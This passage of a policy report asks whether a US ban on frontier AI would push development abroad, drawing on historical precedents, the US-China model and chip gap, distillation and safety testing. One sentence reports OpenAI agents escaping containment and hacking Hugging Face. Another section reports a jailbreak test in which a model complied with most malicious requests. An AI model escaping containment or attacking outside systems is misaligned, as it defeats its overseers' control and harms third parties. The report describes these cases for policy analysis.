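Bitcoin is an extreme case, however. Miners can ship their machines abroad and plug them in there. The network also adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle about every two weeks to keep paying out coins at much the same rate however many computers take part. When the Chinese machines shut down, the remaining ones were earning more within weeks. AI companies abroad would also gain customers if the American labs had to stop, but only once they had a model good enough to replace the American ones.

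### Stem cell research after the US funding limits

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and scientists had first isolated them in 1998, by a process that destroys the embryo. Scientists could still legally create and study new lines with private or state money.

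Early evidence suggested that human embryonic stem cell research was moving abroad. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, counted published papers and concluded that the United States was falling behind. The US share of papers fell from a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, surveyed scientists. Stem cell researchers who led their own labs were 5.3 times as likely as those in other biomedical fields to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year, according to the excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006).

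Not every scientist who is offered a job abroad takes it, though. The best-known scientist to leave was Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to Britain in 2001. But Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, points out that Pedersen, who cited political uncertainty, had decided to go before Bush announced the policy. Scientists' addresses on later papers show a rise in moves abroad in 2003, but it was too small to distinguish from chance and soon reversed. Pedersen's case does suggest that a country can lose people while it is still debating a restriction.

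Later studies found that the United States recovered. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) traced the papers that cited a core set of early stem cell discoveries. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, they compared these with papers citing early work on RNA interference, a gene-silencing technique that appeared at about the same time and was not affected by the policy. American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, but most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite universities made up nearly all of their shortfall by finding other funding. Researchers who worked with foreign partners were also less affected.

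Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of the 1,847 papers they counted up to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. This doesn't really contradict the earlier finding, since an average over a decade can hide a two-year dip. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share rose from 22 percent in 1998–2001 to 31 percent in 2006–2008, while the American share in RNA interference fell from 47 to 34 percent. But the 22 percent figure is unreliable, because scientists published only a few dozen papers on human embryonic stem cells in the field's first five years.

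Much of the work that moved went to other American states. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004, and in 2007 the states together provided $250 million. About a third of the job offers in Levine's survey were for positions in California. From about 2007, output rose sharply in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did. A federal ban on AI development would apply in every state, so developers could not avoid it by moving within the country.

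The work Bush most wanted to stop, the creation of new cell lines, did shift abroad. American scientists lost ground and countries with permissive rules took a larger share, particularly between 2002 and 2005. Scientists and others in three of those countries, China, India and Brazil, told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a mark in the field. Americans also worked around the limits through partnerships, writing papers with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive countries, compared with 1.5 times in similar fields.

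Countries that were stricter than the United States about embryonic stem cell research did worse in the field. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, where laws or strong cultural norms held the research back. Together these countries produced 25 percent of the papers on RNA interference but only 11 percent of those on embryonic stem cells. Legal prohibitions, such as the proposed bans on large AI models, seem to reduce a country's share of a field much more than limits on public money do.

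The fourth claim was only partly true. Britain was one of the permissive countries, yet a public regulator there had to license every project that used human embryos, so a country can allow research that another forbids and still supervise it closely. South Korea was also permissive, and there Hwang Woo-suk fabricated his celebrated results on cloned stem cells.

### Modified crops in Europe and encryption in the United States

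The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Europe had been early to the technology, and Belgian scientists were among the first to engineer a plant, in 1983. The European Commission's research centre found that applications for field trials fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, and that 39 percent of the companies and institutes it surveyed had cancelled research projects. The effects continued long after approvals resumed. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing crops solely for the European market.

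European farmers grew about 120,000 hectares of genetically modified crops in 2018, nearly all of it in Spain, out of some 190 million hectares worldwide. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of modified soya each year to feed its animals. Europe's restriction moved both the research and the farming abroad, while Europeans went on using the product. American companies were already ahead in 1998, and the restriction widened their lead.

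Other countries partly followed Europe. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that European rules and attitudes kept genetically modified crops out of most of Africa, where governments worried about losing European customers. It is also hard to show that the work moved to careless countries. A large 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that the modified foods on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

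The American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s are an example of restricting a technology whose essential input is knowledge that anyone can look up. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only software with short keys, usually 40 bits long. Netscape, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore had a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message encrypted by the weak version.

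When the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, foreign companies supplied it instead, since the mathematics was already public. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. RSA, an American company, set up a subsidiary in Australia and hired two local programmers to write strong encryption there that it could sell abroad. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of the restrictions.

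But American companies kept their lead in software. They could still develop strong encryption and sell it at home, and their browsers remained dominant. The controls moved some work and some sales abroad, and they failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners. The weak export-grade encryption also remained available for years after it stopped serving any purpose, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using its keys.

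### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Laboratories seem to have respected the pause throughout. In February 1975 about 140 scientists from more than a dozen countries met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for more dangerous experiments, while still ruling out the most hazardous ones. The United States and Britain turned these conclusions into official guidelines in 1976.

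The second claim failed here because other countries did follow. The conditions for this were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the work, and the people who ran them knew one another. They depended on a small number of public funders that could cut off anyone who broke the rules. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, and no company yet had a product to sell, so scientists lost very little by waiting.

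Once there was money to be made, laboratories started looking for ways around the rules. In 1978 several teams were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. The American guidelines required the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert to use a maximum-security laboratory. He could not get one at home, so he took his team to a British military site at Porton Down, where the experiment failed. A rival team working with the new company Genentech made insulin first. It built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells, so much lighter rules applied. Gilbert's work moved abroad to a place with better containment, contrary to the fourth claim.

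At about the time of Asilomar, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering for biological weapons, despite having signed a treaty against them. The pause among civilian scientists did not cause this programme and could not have prevented it. Voluntary restraint worked among people who published their results, but a government would learn little from it about what a rival's army was doing.

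### Rules that companies adopt abroad

Restraint can also spread through trade. Companies often follow EU rules everywhere because they want to sell in Europe and find it cheaper to make one product than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". When the EU required a standard charging port for phones, Apple changed its new iPhones worldwide in 2023. Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's 2018 privacy law to its customers in every country.

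The effect depends on what the rule applies to. A company can escape a limit on what its factory does by moving the factory, but a rule covering everything sold to European consumers applies wherever the company is based. Bradford also thinks the market must be too valuable to abandon and the European product must be hard to separate from the company's others. Many small companies do abandon the market. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the privacy law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear.

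The EU's AI Act applies to providers in other countries if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that this rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the law by setting up elsewhere, but also examines gaps that might remain. A company could place a human decision-maker between its system and its European customers, then argue that a person produced the final output. It could also train a model outside Europe and exploit doubts about how far EU copyright law reaches.

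A law of this kind can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it does much less to stop a lab from training a dangerous model that it keeps for its own use or sells only elsewhere. The proposed American bans apply to development itself, so their supporters could not rely on the Brussels effect to spread them.

### What pollution rules do to industry

Economists have tested displacement most thoroughly with pollution rules. When a country makes its factories pay to clean up, some production moves to places with weaker rules, which economists call pollution havens, but usually not much. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American manufacturing from 1977 to 1986 and estimated that a 1 percent rise in an industry's pollution-control costs increased net imports by about 0.4 percent from Canada and 0.2 percent from Mexico. For the industries whose costs rose most, the cost increases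 still accounted for more than half of the growth in trade over the period.

Rema Hanna found in 2010 that American multinationals facing stricter air-quality rules increased their foreign assets by about 5 percent and their foreign output by about 9 percent, without abandoning their American plants.

The average effect is small because pollution control is usually a small part of a factory's costs. Companies also care about workers, transport and customers. Steelworks and refineries, which pollute heavily, are particularly hard to move. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found in 2005 that rules had a larger effect on trade in industries that could relocate easily.

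This research suggests that testing and reporting duties would move little AI work abroad, since they cost a frontier lab far less than its chips do. But it is little help in predicting the effects of a ban, because the effect of a 10 percent rise in costs doesn't show what would happen if the activity became a crime.

### What AI companies have done so far

People who say that regulation drives AI away may mean that a company moves an office, that it withholds a product, or that a country loses its technical leadership. So far there is clear evidence only of withheld products.

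Companies that threaten to leave over AI regulation have mostly stayed. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI has since opened offices in several European cities. In California, critics of a 2024 bill warned that it would push AI companies out of the state, and the governor vetoed it. A milder successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and no frontier lab is known to have left because of it. This is weak evidence about how companies would respond to stricter rules, because publishing a safety protocol is much easier than rebuilding a research team in another state. SB 53 also applies to large developers that operate in California from elsewhere, so moving would not necessarily exempt a company.

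Companies have often delayed products in Europe. Google's Bard chatbot arrived there in July 2023, four months after its American launch. Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 after the Irish privacy regulator objected to its use of Europeans' posts for training, and released a limited version in March 2025. Apple held back its AI features on European iPhones until April 2025. Privacy and competition law caused most of these delays, so they are not evidence against the AI Act. The companies did not move their research in response, and went on developing the products in the United States.

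Some companies changed their practices instead of moving. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored it about a month later with age checks and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers safety, copyright and transparency. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta also barred people and companies based in the EU from using the Llama 4 models under its standard licence. All of these companies kept selling to Europeans in some form.

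Nobody can yet blame the AI Act for a loss of technical leadership, because Europe was already well behind the United States when the act became law in 2024. Europe had less private investment and fewer large data centres, and its best-known developer, the French company Mistral, was still small. The act may make it harder to catch up, but no study has separated its effect from these older disadvantages. California's labs have stayed at the frontier under SB 53. Both laws permit the work they regulate, so these cases mainly weaken the claim that any regulation at all moves the lead abroad.

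### When is displacement likely?

The table compares the technologies that governments or scientists restricted directly. Only in Bitcoin mining did all four claims broadly hold.

| Case | Did it slow those it bound? | Did others decline to follow? | Could others continue? | Were they less careful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Yes, though much continued illegally | Mostly | Yes | Yes, in their use of dirtier electricity |
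| Stem cell funding | For about two years | Partly; some countries were stricter | Yes | In some places |
| Modified crops | Yes | Partly; much of Africa followed | Yes | No clear evidence of harm |
| Encryption exports | It slowed sales more than research | Mostly | Yes | They sold what Washington wanted to restrict |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, for some months | No | Yes | Not among open laboratories |

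The third claim was true in every case, so it cannot explain why the outcomes differed so much. Having the means to continue is a matter of degree. How quickly others could take over the work depended on four conditions.

How quickly work moved abroad depended mostly on how easily its equipment could be moved. Bitcoin miners relocated within months, while heavy industry barely moved. AI falls between the two. A company cannot ship a data centre, but it can rent one in another country and send a trained model there in hours. Researchers can move too, though the stem cell scientists mostly preferred to stay if someone at home would pay them.

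When work is cheap to start, newcomers can replace whoever has to stop. A small team could write an encryption program in 1999, and anyone with a few machines could mine Bitcoin. Training a frontier model costs so much that only large companies and governments could take over that work, although smaller groups can still improve open-weight models.

Displacement also requires rivals that are already near the frontier. American seed companies were ahead of Europe's before the EU stopped approving genetically modified crops, and capable stem cell laboratories in Britain and Israel were ready to expand. If the nearest rival is years behind, a restriction gives it time to catch up but does not immediately give it the lead.

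The last condition for work to move elsewhere is that the restricting country and its allies do not control something the work requires. The funders of recombinant DNA research could withhold grants, and the EU can withhold access to its market. The US government had no similar leverage over foreign programmers, who could read the published mathematics of encryption. Such control may only delay rivals, as American and British control of uranium ore delayed the Soviet bomb programme. For AI, the obvious thing to control is advanced chips. A government that stopped its own labs but kept exporting those chips would be supplying whoever took over the work.

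## Could China or another country take the lead if the United States stopped?

China is the only country besides the United States with labs near the frontier, so it would be the most likely new leader if American labs stopped. On most tests, its best models are three to ten months behind. Chinese labs would find it easier to catch up than to move ahead, because they learn from American models and depend on chips that the US government can withhold.

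### How far behind are Chinese models?

To measure the gap, researchers usually take one model's score, find the first leading model that scored as high, and count the days between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears.

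Average measures of the lag are steadier. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind closed models since January 2026 on a broader index from Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that this lag lets closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, or about 12 hours of work instead of seven.

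The gap seems wider in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had tested slightly older Chinese models and put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so their results do not show that the gap has grown since.

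*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong analysing 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag behind closed ones by much longer on tests whose questions are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
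| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

All these figures leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and American labs sometimes withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If a ban took effect tomorrow, those models would be part of the American lead unless someone stole them. But the figures also leave out China's closed models, some of which may be better than those its companies offer for download.

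### The shortage of chips

China is much further behind in compute than in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the chips inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

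Cottier and Bye concluded that the Horinger site in China was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so the whole site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a wide uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

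Seven percent is still enough to train a large model. At 40 percent of their top speed, 81,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. Colossus 2 could do it in under three days. The shortage therefore mainly limits the size of the largest runs, the number of experiments researchers can try, and the number of customers a company can serve.

Huawei designs most of China's own AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia's chips will provide about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei's. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data quickly to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories improve, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly three times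 to nine. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output, so the overall gap could widen even as the memory shortage eases.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites similar estimates to argue for tighter export controls. It puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain commercially if they had fewer chips. But there is little reason to doubt its 2026 figure, which matches the one from Somala and Bye, who work for a research group that sells no models. Anthropic's commercial interest matters more in judging its policy recommendations.

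China also has an advantage in electricity. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate committee that the country had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). It also keeps at least 80 percent more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep 15 percent more. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one*, think this power could help China narrow the gap. Plentiful electricity makes inefficient chips more practical to use, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

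### Renting American chips abroad

Chinese labs have used much more compute than Huawei could supply, because they rented Nvidia chips abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, this rented capacity was equivalent to about one million H100s in 2026 and was on course to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

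Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model, got the vast majority of its Nvidia capacity from data centres outside China and relied on it to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1. Parekh (2026) reports this in *AI*, in a newsletter post summarising reporting by The Information and the New York Times. K3 was therefore largely a product of American hardware, even though it seems to show how little export controls achieved.

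On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop this. ABC News reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. Parekh writes that existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, and that Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba warned the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

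AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the new controls to hurt Chinese AI labs in the short term but to give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip production. China was already pressing its companies to buy domestic chips and blocking some imports from Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, which Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If this is true, Chinese companies can already train very large models without Nvidia chips. Because a large model is not necessarily a good one, it is less clear whether they can train frontier models this way.

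A US ban on frontier training would make these controls harder to maintain. American labs buy a large share of Nvidia's output, and if they had to stop, Nvidia would have many unsold chips and a strong incentive to lobby for permission to sell them to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

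### How much does China learn from American labs?

Distillation is the most direct way for Chinese developers to benefit from American progress, and it saves compute because the expensive American model has to solve each problem only once. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba. Alibaba's researchers later used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller models.

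People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards large-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. American officials have a motive to give Chinese engineers little credit, and people close to Chinese firms have a motive to give them more. The documents show that distillation is common but not how much worse Chinese models would be without it.

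The best available estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese labs comes from researchers at DeepSeek. According to Parekh's summary, they discussed the question in October and thought their gap with American labs could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation became impossible. That would mean distillation saves them three to six months, a substantial advantage but not the whole explanation for their success. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models leave a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

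Chinese labs also learn from what American companies publish or demonstrate. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which showed that a model could reason much better if it practised on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI kept the method secret, but other labs now knew that this kind of training worked. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count. DeepSeek also published its method, and American labs learned from it.

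If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would lose only some of this help. They could still distil any American model that remained on sale, which would help them reach the level where the Americans had stopped. Distillation would help them much less in going beyond that level, because a student model learns mainly what its teacher can already do. They would also have to find out for themselves which expensive ideas were worth trying.

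Suppose that Chinese labs are six months behind and that half of their progress depends on new American work. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would advance at half their former speed and need a year to catch up. Nobody has measured the share that depends on American work, and it may be much smaller than half. More automated research would also reduce it, because a lab that can use its own models to invent and test new methods needs to copy less. Since the time to catch up depends on this share, the current gap in months is a poor guide to how long an American lead would last.

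### Would a Chinese lead be more dangerous?

Anthropic's *2028* paper describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the use of AI in democracies. It leads China by 12 to 24 months in 2028, and democracies set the rules for the technology. In the second, the United States does none of this, Chinese labs catch up or pull ahead, and the Chinese government uses AI for surveillance and repression on a scale human officials could never manage. Anthropic adds that a close race would tempt labs in both countries to skip safety work, and that China would be easier to negotiate with if it were well behind.

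Events since May have partly tested this. The government has restricted rented chips and the labs have acted against distillation, yet the DeepSeek researchers expected a gap of nine months, below the bottom of Anthropic's range. They made that estimate before the November rule, so the real effect may be larger. The paper also assumes that American labs carry on. If they stopped, chip controls could delay China from reaching the frontier but would not prevent it.

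Anthropic mainly fears what an authoritarian government would do with AI that worked as intended. Carelessness is a separate danger, and people who worry mostly about losing control of AI would want to know whether Chinese labs take fewer precautions. The Chinese government does regulate them. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their service could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. Under a technical standard, companies are supposed to test whether the model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer.

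These conditions for release are stricter than any in American federal law, but the tests concentrate on what a chatbot might tell the public, and the standard's list of risks begins with content that threatens state power or contradicts socialist values. The 2023 rules also exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to people in China. A Chinese lab could therefore train a very powerful model for its own use without registering it, and this internal use worries many people who fear losing control of AI.

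The state also has less formal ways to influence its labs. State-backed investors own about 1 percent of some ByteDance and Alibaba subsidiaries, and these stakes come with a say in how the subsidiaries are run. Officials can encourage or discourage purchases of foreign chips, and Reuters found that they promote distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Beijing has been willing to hurt profitable industries before. It stopped approving new video games for about nine months in 2018, and it banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. It could probably slow its AI labs faster than Washington could, without waiting for a new law.

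It is less certain that China would want to take the lead. Chinese policy has concentrated on spreading AI through the economy, and Rendall and colleagues saw no sign of a secret rush to build superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the company's goal.

### What the safety tests show

Chinese models generally do worse than American ones on published safety tests. When CAISI, the US government's testing body, used a common jailbreaking technique on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested, according to Anthropic. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear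 weapons. In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and hazardous biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

These tests measure whether a model helps people who want to do harm, but they reveal little about whether it would deceive its developers or resist correction, which matters more if the fear is losing control. Part of the difference also arises because the models' weights are published, not because the models are Chinese. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, whether it is Amazon's Ergo or Kimi. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models closed, which would let them maintain safeguards if they chose to build any.

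Moonshot has shown that a Chinese lab will sometimes give up capability for safety. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But the model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33 percent, and nobody can withdraw it now that Moonshot has published it.

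This evidence supports the claim that Chinese labs are less careful about misuse. It is weaker evidence that they would be more likely to lose control of an advanced system. American labs have also lost control of systems, including the OpenAI agents that escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face.

### How Chinese commentators see the American debate

Most of the Chinese experts Qi interviewed for Global Times in September did not believe the Americans were serious about slowing down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a way for companies to save face, because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, thought Americans assume that whoever gets ahead will push them down, as they would do to others. He wanted the major economies to coordinate, as did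 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

Global Times is a state newspaper and was very unlikely to print experts who praised American restraint, but the article is still evidence of how Beijing wants people to understand the debate. None of the experts it quotes argues that China should use an American pause to take the lead, or suggests that China would pause too.

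Other Chinese figures take the danger more seriously. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Chhabra quotes a different part of the same session, in which Xi said that China must "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies. The Chinese government probably believes both that AI is risky and that China needs to catch up.

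### Could the work move to the Gulf or Europe?

A ban might also lead American companies to move their work to friendlier countries. The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, and are already building for American customers. The United Arab Emirates plans a campus of up to five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its users. In November 2025 the US government agreed to let G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each company's full allotment would have the computing power of nearly 90,000 H100s by the performance figures that Cottier and Bye use, slightly more than Huawei has running at Horinger.

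But the Gulf's data centres depend on American permission. Export rules cover Nvidia's chips wherever they go, and Washington could refuse further licences or grant them only on condition that nobody uses the chips to train a forbidden model. Reclaiming chips that were already there would be harder. A Gulf government that lost access to Nvidia could not easily turn to Huawei. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

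Europe has more researchers but less compute. It already has part of a frontier lab, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. An American ban could bind Google, and its London staff might then leave to start a British company. They would need investors and tens of thousands of chips, and the British government would have to allow the work. Development in the European Union would not necessarily be careless, because the AI Act imposes duties on developers.

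Congress could extend a ban beyond American territory. The embargo on Cuba binds foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has stopped American investors from funding Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In October 2022 the government also began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

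| What might move | What the United States could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Apply the ban to foreign subsidiaries | Founders can start a new foreign company |
| Chips | Refuse licences or attach conditions | Chips already abroad are hard to recover |
| Investment | Extend the rule on Chinese AI to other countries | Foreign investors can replace American money |
| Researchers | Require licences for technical help | Foreign citizens can go home |

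The last weakness could matter most for China, because a ban would leave the many Chinese nationals at American labs without the work they came to do. The United States lost Qian Xuesen, who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in this way. In 1950 officials accused him of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. Export rules could forbid today's researchers to take controlled technical knowledge with them, but are very hard to enforce once someone has left.

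An American company that wanted to escape a ban would need a host country with chips, electricity and a government willing to defy Washington. China is the only country with large supplies of its own chips, but most American labs could not move there. A ban seems more likely to strengthen existing foreign labs, as individual researchers move to them, than to drive a whole American lab abroad.

### Are users already moving to Chinese models?

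The lead can also shift if customers switch to Chinese open-weight models because they fear sudden American intervention, as The Cairo Review suggests. The June restriction on Fable 5 showed that this fear is reasonable, since a company that had built a product on the model could lose access because of a dispute it had no part in. Neither the American nor the Chinese government could have switched off a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

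Parekh notes that Chinese models led worldwide use this year on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Price could explain most of this. Mozilla found that the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader on one index and cost 60 percent as much. Anthropic, which benefits when businesses choose closed models, says that large businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. No study has compared users' choices before and after an American intervention, so the claim that government pressure drives users to Chinese models is plausible but unproven.

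Popularity also brings in less money for a Chinese lab than it would for an American one. A business that runs Kimi on its own servers may pay Moonshot little or nothing, so it does little to fund the next model. If an American ban on new frontier models left a Chinese model as the best on the market, its developer could keep the weights private and charge for access. Customers around the world would then be funding the kind of development that the ban had stopped in the United States.

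## Can a country slow its AI developers without losing its lead?

A country that leads in AI could use its lead to develop more carefully, as long as no rival overtakes it. Researchers have modelled this choice as a race in which taking precautions slows a country down. They reach different conclusions about whether a leader can hold back alone and stay ahead, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the follower can do.

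### How racing makes developers less careful

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

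Each team values a safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins safely, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

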